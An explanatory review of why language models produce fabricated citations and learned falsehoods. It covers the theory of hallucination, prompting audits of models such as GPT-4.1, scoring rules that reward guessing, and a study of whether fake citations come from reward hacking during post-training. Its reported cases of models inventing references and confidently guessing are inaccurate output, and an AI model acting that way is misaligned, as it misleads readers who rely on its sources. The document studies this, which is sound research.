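# False Facts and Fabricated Citations in Language Models: Why They Persist, and What Factual Editing and Unlearning Can Correct

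## Invented references, learned falsehoods and what it means to remove them

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. These models sometimes generate plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One form is the fabricated citation, which either refers to a work that does not exist or gives a real work invented authors, title, venue or year. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats invented works and wrong details as distinct failures. The distinction matters to readers because a citation with the wrong year still refers to a paper they can look for. Another form is the learned falsehood, a false claim that a model picked up from its training text and repeats.

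Developers cannot delete a false claim from a language model the way an editor deletes a false entry from an encyclopedia, and the reason depends on whether the model learned the claim or invented it. A model does in some sense store a learned falsehood, but mixed in with everything else it has learned. It usually composes a fabricated citation when someone asks, so there is nothing specific to delete.

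### How a language model arrives at a reference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole passage of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ is therefore a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

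P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates next-word prediction with a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could sensibly continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, a model can answer the same question differently each time. None of the probabilities it assigns to those continuations measures truth, and it produces true and false references by the same computation.

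The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Almost all current models are transformers, a design that arranges the weights in a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer revises the list at every token position. Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information between positions. For example, when the next token has to belong to a journal's name, attention can draw on the words "customer" and "data" earlier in the text. The MLP processes each position separately, and interpretability researchers have traced much factual recall to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

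Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model starts with random weights and predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, with its weights adjusted slightly after each batch of predictions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stage would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. Post-training then uses example answers and feedback on the model's own answers to make it respond helpfully to questions and, often, to reduce hallucinations.

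A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its weights alone. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that models memorize a portion of their training data almost exactly. A model may thus reproduce a famous reference in full but have only scattered pieces of an obscure one. OpenAI's account, which compares parametric memory to a teacher's understanding after long study and denies that models keep copies of their training text, is therefore too simple.

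Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by the recency, frequency and monetary value of their purchases. The request specified a format with fields for author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages. GPT-4.1 filled in every field, but the article does not exist. Its title includes "CLV", short for customer lifetime value, which a real paper, *RFM and CLV* (Fader, Hardie and Lee, 2005), connects with RFM.

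| Part of the reference | What GPT-4.1 produced | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 paper on product preferences; no known source for the other two |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", by Fader and colleagues |
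| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal, apart from one comma |
| Year, volume, issue, pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | No such article |

The two titles share their first four words and diverge at the fifth. The volume number is also plausible, because the journal had reached volume 14 by 2013. Niimi compared the output with real bibliographies and concluded from this that the model probably combined several genuine records. Niimi did not trace the computation inside GPT-4.1.

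### Composed, learned, or published and then learned

The RFM reference belongs to the composed kind. In such a case, the weights encode tendencies, for example that certain surnames occur in marketing research, that "RFM and CLV" opens a title, and that a journal reference ends in a volume and page range. Each of these is accurate or at least useful. The weights probably don't store a link between this title and these four authors. Researchers call such a link a factual association. It consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a paper, "was written by" and its author. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found the same recombination outside Niimi's example when it checked the reference lists in 50 surveys of language-model research. Few references were fabricated, and those few joined real bibliographic elements into publications that do not exist.

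Repeating a question is a rough way to test whether a model composed a false answer or learned it. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for one co-author's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A model that had learned one wrong date would tend to give that date each time. But a repeated answer doesn't reliably show that the model learned it, because composed answers can also recur. With the randomness turned down, the software picks the same likely tokens every time, and different users who ask about the same topic lead the model to build its answers from the same pieces.

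A learned falsehood, by contrast, comes from false statements in the training data. Suppose that thousands of web pages state that people use only a tenth of their brains. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting those pages well, so the weights come to favor "ten percent" after a question about how much of their brains people use, just as they come to favor "Paris" after a question about the capital of France. The model then holds a specific association between a question and a wrong answer, and nothing in the weights marks it as false. Kalai and colleagues assume that any large training corpus contains errors and half-truths. Post-training can reduce how often a model repeats the common ones.

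Some invented references get into print. An author pastes one into a manuscript, a journal publishes it, an index lists it, and a later model may train on the result as if the work were real. The early steps certainly happen. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three computational linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes receiving, as an editor of an academic journal, a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", a 2021 article attributed to Williamson, who had never written it. A search turned up the same title with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, in a different journal and year. According to a summary by Digital Humanities Now, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by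 generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a later analysis found that the versions of this reference combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

Indexes help invented references spread. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar cannot match a bibliography entry to a document, it may create a record from the entry alone, which then collects citations like a real paper. The invented reference credited to Williamson and Piattoeva had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may have made the first error, although Tay doubts that the dates are reliable.

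Whether models go on to learn these references is much less certain. Tay thinks it unlikely, because each one makes up a tiny fraction of the training text, but knew of no experiment on the question. There is better evidence that models have learned a nonsense phrase. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, in which scanning software had joined words from neighboring columns. Decades later the term appeared in papers from Iran, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The three researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, which suggests that the error came from the newer training data. The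 most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the term.

Once a model has learned a published invention, the weights hold it in the same way as any other learned falsehood, but copies also remain outside the model in papers and indexes. Many chatbots now use retrieval, looking up documents when a user asks a question and answering from them. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper, and it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports a deliberate case, in which researchers published material about a fictitious disease and chatbots then described it as real. Such answers alone do not show whether a model learned the claim in training or had just looked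 it up. The distinction matters for any repair, because changing the weights does not correct the web pages a chatbot retrieves.

### Why a model has no delete operation

A training step can be written in one line:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and L measures how badly the model predicted the current batch of text. The gradient ∇L shows how much a small increase in each weight would raise L, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The subtraction moves the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

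Each batch contains many documents, so the adjustment combines the effects of all of them. The weights it changes also affect predictions on many other subjects. Even if a developer logged every adjustment and subtracted the one that included a false document, the document's effects on later adjustments would remain, because each later step started from weights it had already altered. Training also doesn't produce a table that links a sentence to the weights behind it. Bogen and colleagues note that deleting information from a model is not like deleting data from a database.

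The training text, on the other hand, can be handled like a database. A developer can find and remove a document, then train a new model from scratch on the rest. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" for removing data, but for large models it is usually too expensive to do on request. It also doesn't guarantee that the new model won't generate the removed information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number, which a model trained without it may still generate because it has learned from other numbers what telephone numbers look like.

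The RFM reference is in nearly the same situation. If the cited article appeared nowhere in the training text, there is no document to remove. A developer could remove the paper by Fader and colleagues and every mention of it from the training text, but the new model would lose a true reference and could still combine a plausible title with a plausible journal.

### Replacing, suppressing, removing, abstaining

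People who ask for a false statement to be "taken out" of a model may want any of several things, one of which is a different answer in its place. Factual editing changes a model so that it gives a new answer to a particular factual question, ideally with locality, meaning that unrelated answers stay the same. It suits learned falsehoods because they involve a definite question and usually have a correct answer to substitute. It fits the RFM reference badly because an edit might make the model reply that this article does not exist, but the model could still invent a different title the next time someone asks for papers on RFM.

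Suppression only requires that the model stop stating something. Developers can train the model further to avoid a topic, or leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that checks the output before the user sees it. The information may still be in the weights, where an unusual prompt can bring it out. Bogen and colleagues also class model editing as suppression, which seems right because a successful edit changes what the model says when asked but doesn't guarantee that the old answer is gone.

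Removal goes further than suppression, since it requires that nobody be able to recover the information from the model's weights. Most people expect this of unlearning, the research field that tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. But according to Bogen and colleagues, most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress information. Ordinary questions can't show whether a method has removed a claim or suppressed it, because the model may give the same replies in both cases. Suppression may be enough for a chatbot that repeats a harmless myth. Private data is a harder case, particularly once anyone can download the weights and work on them.

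Abstention changes when a model answers without changing the facts it has learned. If asked for papers on RFM, a model that abstains would respond that it cannot name one with confidence. Abstention is the natural remedy for fabricated citations because it acts on guessing in general and does not require a list of the false references a model might produce. It helps less with learned falsehoods, because a model may assign them as high a probability as it assigns to true statements. Training also discourages abstention. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

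Some search tools for academic literature avoid fabricated citations by not having the model write the references. In one design that Tay describes, the model writes only an identifier for a document that the tool has retrieved, and ordinary software checks the identifier and inserts the stored reference. This prevents the model from making up an author but doesn't change its parametric memory.

### The kinds of evidence

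Several kinds of research address these questions, and each answers a different part. Mathematical theory can prove that some errors must follow from certain assumptions about training, but it cannot show whether a particular false sentence was learned or composed. Prompting experiments, such as Niimi's work relating accuracy to a reference's citation count, measure what models produce, so researchers have to infer what is inside. Audits of the scientific literature count the fabricated citations that reached print, usually without proof of who or what made them up. Interpretability researchers examine and alter models' internal activity to find where a fact is stored, which requires access to the weights. In training experiments, researchers plant a false claim and so know exactly what text the model was trained on, but the conditions are more artificial than ordinary pretraining. Tests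 of factual editing and unlearning check whether a change survives rephrased questions, and the more demanding ones try to bring the old information back. Case reports on deployed systems record how providers responded when someone asked them to correct a false statement about a real person or subject, but outsiders can seldom inspect the model.

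## Theory: why training produces false statements and leaves them in place

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used a proof to argue that pretraining causes errors even when every training sentence is true. The proof applies most strongly to subjects where nothing in the text separates true statements from false ones. In the same paper, they separately explain why post-training has not removed these errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for Nature and adds experiments.

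### From generating a statement to judging it

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only copies sentences from an error-free training text. But both are bad at matching the probabilities with which texts of all kinds occur, which is what pretraining rewards. The proof concerns models that do this well.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Training text comes from a probability distribution p, which never produces an error. The model has distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ assigns to E.

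They then compare generating text with a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. The task is to label texts as valid or as errors, where half of the test items come from p and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, since it already assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". (A model that generated nothing but errors, all equally often, would give each of them exactly 1/|E|.) The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, and the theorem ties it to the error rate:

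err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a limited sense. It is the gap between how often the model generates a text above the threshold and how often p produces one of those texts. When δ is zero, the model is like a weather forecaster whose average prediction matches the share of days on which it rains.

The factor of two comes from the two ways of mislabeling a text. An error above the threshold makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Valid texts below the threshold have to be counted together. Suppose they make up 30% of what p produces. They then make up 15% of the test, all of it mislabeled. A calibrated model also generates texts from below the threshold 30% of the time, but each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account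 for at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If a model generated its above-threshold texts too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by some single factor would improve its predictions, so training would already have corrected the mismatch. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. However, those measurements used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from free text.

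### Birthdays, and facts that appear once

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, although texts that mention the birthday always give the right date. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model labels them all as errors. Only the right date is mislabeled, but it makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", which makes |V|/|E| equal to 2/364, and δ is zero because no date's probability is above the threshold. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

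Deleting one of the wrong dates would barely reduce the error rate. If a developer blocked "3 July", the model would spread its probability over 363 wrong dates and one right one, and would still be wrong 99.7% of the time. Abstaining avoids these errors and is consistent with the inequality. A model that always answered "I don't know" would put all its probability on a response that never appears here in the training text, so δ would be 1 and the lower bound would fall below zero.

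Over many people, the error rate depends on how many birthdays are missing from the training text. Nobody can count these directly, but they can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in a 1953 paper on species. If a fifth of a naturalist's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species. Kalai and colleagues apply this Good–Turing estimate to facts. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples.

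The step from missing facts to errors is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If the training text never answered a question, nothing the model learned can depend on the answer, so one may imagine that someone picks the answer at random after training has finished. On average, the classifier is then wrong half the time on such questions. Doubling the half, as the theorem does, gives back the whole share of missing facts. For facts without any pattern, with a probability of at least 99%:

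err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated model should make errors on at least about 20% of birthdays. The guaranteed minimum gets closer to 20% as N grows. It is only about 8% with a million examples, because the term in N is still large, and about 19% with a billion.

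A model need not get the singletons themselves wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learner that memorizes every answer it sees, even once, and guesses only on the others. Its error rate is still close to sr, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear at all. Country capitals appear often, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound does not predict errors on them, which is consistent with how rarely models get them wrong.

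Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for text generated without a question. Their example is a sentence about what somebody had for lunch and why. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model made up complete sentences of this kind, nearly all would be false. The later proof also covers questions, abstention, and errors unrelated to missing facts, such as miscounted letters. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

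### Rarely cited papers

A rarely cited paper usually differs from a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. Few references are therefore singletons, apart from very recent ones, and it is not statistically inevitable that a model will invent titles. The argument may be weaker for details such as issue numbers, which many listings leave out.

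The singleton bound also assumes that each question has one right answer. A request for papers on RFM analysis has many right answers, and a model could respond with the few papers it has learned well. So the bound doesn't show that GPT-4.1 had to invent the article it gave Niimi.

Kalai and colleagues suggest instead that the models are to blame, since a neural network is a less reliable store of publication titles than a database built from the same text. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, make this idea precise. They imagine N possible questions with K possible answers each, of which a model sees M answered in training and has B bits of memory for the answers. With D(r) as the lowest error rate that r bits per fact allow, they prove that

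error rate ≥ (M/N) × D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first term covers errors on facts that were in the training data but that the model had too little memory to keep intact, and the second covers guesses on questions whose answers were not in the data. For the first term, if each question has ten possible answers, perfect recall of one fact takes about 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. If a model has to fit 96 facts into the same 160 bits, the formula for D implies that it will get at least 26% of them wrong, however it encodes them.

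Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on randomly generated names, each paired with a random digit. With the number of trainable weights held fixed, errors on the facts it had been taught rose as the number of facts grew. Limited capacity seems the better explanation for rarely cited papers, since the training text mentioned them but other material competed for the same memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites related work by Pan and colleagues, who explain why limited capacity can favor frequent knowledge over rare facts. Prompting experiments are still needed to find out how many citations a paper needs before a model can recall it. Random digits also differ from references, whose parts a model can partly predict from one another.

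### Why the errors survive post-training

The bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Post-training can break their calibration, and Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why it could not eliminate hallucination. They argue that it has not done so because developers select models by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing.

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing brings 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" brings none. The same holds for any chance above zero, including one in 365. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still scoring zero. A model that is right with probability c then expects to score

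c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The 10% guess loses points at every threshold above 10%, while a well-founded answer continues to pay unless the threshold is very strict:

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score, 10% chance of being right | Expected score, 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
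| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave only a little. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, despite making almost four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

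Some school examinations have penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, which for Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated a penalty, all four models scored higher with it.

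They also scored higher with no penalty, but that result is weaker evidence because the researchers had replaced the safeguard in that test with an instruction to choose the better of two answers, which did not involve abstaining. The results at high penalties are more informative. When each error lost three or nine points, and the models were told so, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if it had refused all 4,326 questions.

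This shows that the models were overconfident and that common tests would not have penalized them for it, but not how much of the overconfidence the tests caused. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Experiments are needed to determine whether post-training makes fabrication more common. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's expected score whenever a search finds nothing.

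### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable for any language model that a computer can run. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes such arguments: no computable model can match every computable function, so a system that answers every question will get some wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, uses a calculator for ordinary sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

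Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, accepts that abstention prevents false answers but shows that, for some kinds of question, it also means withholding some correct ones. For example, no program that always responds, whether with "yes", "no" or an abstention, can answer "yes" to every statement that a formal theory of arithmetic proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. A program that always responds and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. This result depends on the theory being undecidable, and Imamura notes that it doesn't hold for simpler theories. It also doesn't apply to bibliographies, because a program can check whether a finite catalog contains a given paper.

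*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for a different kind of impossibility. It imagines a model that is asked about the outcome of trade talks but has learned only that they took place. If the model invents an agreement, it says something false, and if it refuses to answer, it withholds what it could have said. It could also mention the talks and admit that the outcome is unknown. The paper objects that users may find this third reply irritating, which is a reason models might not give it but doesn't prove that they can't.

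*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) raises a harder problem for abstention. It makes the task as easy as possible by assuming that there is a finite list of facts, that the model has seen all of them without errors, and that it may treat everything else as false. The singleton argument doesn't apply because no fact is missing from training. The model only has to recognize what is on the list, but its memory is limited. Suppose it accepts every listed fact and also, by mistake, a share ε of the false statements. When false statements vastly outnumber facts, the paper's theorem shows that this requires log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. An error share of 1% requires 6.6 bits per fact, and 0.1% requires 10. Each further tenfold reduction requires another 3.3 bits, and no finite amount of memory brings the share to zero.

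Guo and Li prove that, under the usual training loss, a model with limited memory does best by giving every fact high confidence, most false statements none, and the remaining false statements exactly the same confidence as the facts. A rule such as "abstain below 90%" can't separate those remaining false statements from the facts. More generally, a stricter rule reduces false answers only by refusing more true ones. Guo and Li found the same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

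The database program is consistent with this result because it stores every answer exactly, and Guo and Li calculate how much memory that takes. A model can therefore avoid hallucination in principle, but doing so from its weights alone may take more memory than training will devote to rare facts. This matters for references because plausible ones that don't exist far outnumber real ones. Looking references up avoids the problem because they are then stored outside the model.

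### Falsehoods already in the training text

All of these proofs concern models that learn from true statements. Kalai and colleagues also list errors in the training data as a cause of hallucination, but they don't analyze them formally because they consider the connection self-evident. They expect real training text, which contains errors, to produce higher error rates than their bound. Repetition makes a model less likely to invent an answer in place of a true fact, but it also makes the model more likely to learn a myth. The theory doesn't predict which false claims a model will learn or how many repetitions that takes.

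The proposed scoring has a similar gap. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to the false claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. That clears even a 90% threshold, and by the model's own probabilities, answering would gain half a point on average. But because the claim is false, the answer would lose nine points. Developers could at least see from the penalty that the answer was wrong.

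## Prompting experiments: when models recall a reference and when they invent one

The basic experiment is to ask a model for references and look each one up. Naser (2026) recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that in 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Both models are long out of date. Researchers have since tried to find out which references a model can recall, and why it invents one when it can't.

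### How many citations a paper needs

Niimi expected GPT-4.1 to recall often-cited papers better because their details appear more often in training text. To test this, Niimi prompted the model, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up the 100 references in Google Scholar. Only 15 were completely correct. Another 68 matched an existing paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. GPT-4.1 could leave a doubtful field blank, but the prompt required five papers and no explanation, so the model had no way to indicate that it could recall only three.

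For references that matched a real paper, Niimi scored how similar the output was to the true record, with 1 meaning practically identical. The score rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations. A curve fitted to the scores reaches its midpoint at about 90 citations, where Niimi places the start of the model's transition from composing references to recalling them. The upper threshold, about 1,200, is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group.

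Neither number is a guarantee, since GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and journal for a paper with more than 12,000 citations. The sample also contains only papers that GPT-4.1 itself named, so it can't show how well the model would complete the reference for an obscure paper that a user already had in mind.

Models need far more repetition to learn some details of a reference than others. Among the 68 partly wrong references, GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals only from about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and first authors in ordinary discussion, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists. A model can therefore recall part of a reference and invent the rest.

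The year showed no relationship to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates it from the period when a topic was active, but the cause may be the prompt, in which Niimi requested recent papers and gave 2023 as the example year in the output format. All four references that Niimi examines as typical errors are dated 2023, although the real papers are from 2020 to 2022. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models kept the right first author and invented the co-authors. But the journal and year were correct in most of the references that led to a real paper.

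A model can also confuse well-known papers with one another. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote both "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks". GPT-4.1 credited the group with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which does not exist. Niimi thinks the model merged several similar records, and classed this reference as partly wrong rather than invented, so the count of 17 invented references may be too low.

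### Distorted works and invented ones

Naser checked far more references, 69,557 from ten models, against three large databases of scholarly works. The references covered structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and the models produced them without access to search. By Naser's main measure, the share of references that failed the check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser concluded that the models mostly distort real works and seldom invent new ones.

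That conclusion depends on a matching score from 0 to 100, to which the title contributes up to 60 points and the authors and year up to 20 each. A reference needs 80 points to pass. Naser sorted the failures by their best score:

| Naser's category | Best matching score | Share of failed references |
|---|---|---|
| Probable real | 65–79 | 58.3% |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31% |
| Distant chimera | 30–49 | 4.7% |
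| Fabrication | Below 30 | 6.0% |

The largest category consists mostly of genuine papers. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references from this range, it classified 71 as real. A reference with the right authors and year can fall into this category just because the model left off a long subtitle, since omitting half of the title's words lowers the score by 30 points. Counting the whole category as real lowers the failure rate from about 42% to about 17% across all ten models, and from 56.8% to 22.8% for Haiku 4.5.

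The score can also pass references that are wrong. An exact title and year earn 80 points even if every author is invented. In the lower categories, the score measures shared words, which does not reveal how the model produced the title. The RFM reference that GPT-4.1 invented shares six words with the title by Fader and colleagues, out of fourteen distinct words across both titles. It would score about 26 against that paper and count as a fabrication. If GPT-4.1 had also happened to give the right year, the reference would score about 46 and count as a distant chimera. So the audit supports the view that most failed references resemble real works, but it does not establish that the models started from those works and corrupted them.

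Other results from the audit fit Niimi's explanation. All ten models did worse when Naser asked for recent advances than for the most influential papers, with failure rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Recent papers have had less time to appear in training text. (Both rates exceed the overall 42%, apparently because that figure also includes prompts in which the models chose papers from a supplied list.) Failures were also more common in structural engineering (50.1%) than in AI (26.6%). Within the Llama 4 and GPT-5 families, the larger of two models made fewer errors, as expected if limited memory is part of the cause. Newer models were not always better, since Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5.

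Naser asked each question three times. Of the references a model gave only once, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models distinguished real references from false ones even better. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% were real, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Some of this agreement may come from the supplied lists, which every model saw. Still, we would expect this pattern if models recall real references and make up most false ones anew each time.

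Naser also used a control prompt that told the models not to cite papers, and no model cited anything in 3,030 answers. Naser argues from this that fabrication is entirely a response to prompting. But the result shows that the models can follow that instruction, not how often they cite when the prompt doesn't mention references.

### Whether post-training teaches models to fabricate

Poor recall explains why a model can't supply a real reference, but not why it invents one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested one possible reason, reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers give higher scores to answers that cite sources but don't check those sources, a fabricated citation scores as well as a real one, and training could teach the model to fabricate.

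The rival explanation is that the model cannot recall a source and invents a plausible one. To distinguish between the two explanations, Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third were unanswerable because they concerned works that do not exist. A model is unlikely to recall an obscure work and cannot recall a nonexistent one, so if failed recall were the only cause, the model should behave much the same on both. Before running any model, Naboulsi registered the prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure works.

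Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from three families of open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. Each family included a base model and a checkpoint saved after each of three stages of post-training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the later two, it usually learns from comparisons between answers or from rewards for good ones.

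On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last training stage. But fabrication on well-known works rose about as steeply, so the registered prediction of a steeper rise on obscure works failed. It failed again when Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, and this time the estimated rise was slightly steeper on well-known works.

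The starting figure is low because base models seldom cite at all, so it does not show that they recall more. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, and the final version in 76.3%. Most of the increase in fabrication had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before the stages that use preferences or rewards. That timing suggests that the models learned by imitation what a well-sourced answer looks like, and it is harder to explain if they were learning to exploit a reward.

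The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Naboulsi asked each question alone and again with a request for at least two academic citations, and estimated how often the answers contained a fabricated one:

| Models | Question alone | With a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

When Naboulsi instead asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the rate for post-trained models was about 45%, so length accounts for only part of the increase. The fall in base models is less dependable, because a fourth base model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

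The model had the same weights under both prompts, so it had memorized the same things. Poor recall alone therefore can't explain why fabrication more than doubled. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and the combination can explain the increase. If a user asks for two citations and the model can recall none, it can comply by inventing them. Naboulsi acknowledges that this would produce the same results without any reward hacking, and gives the answer "possibly, but not proven". An experiment that changed the reward during training could distinguish the two explanations.

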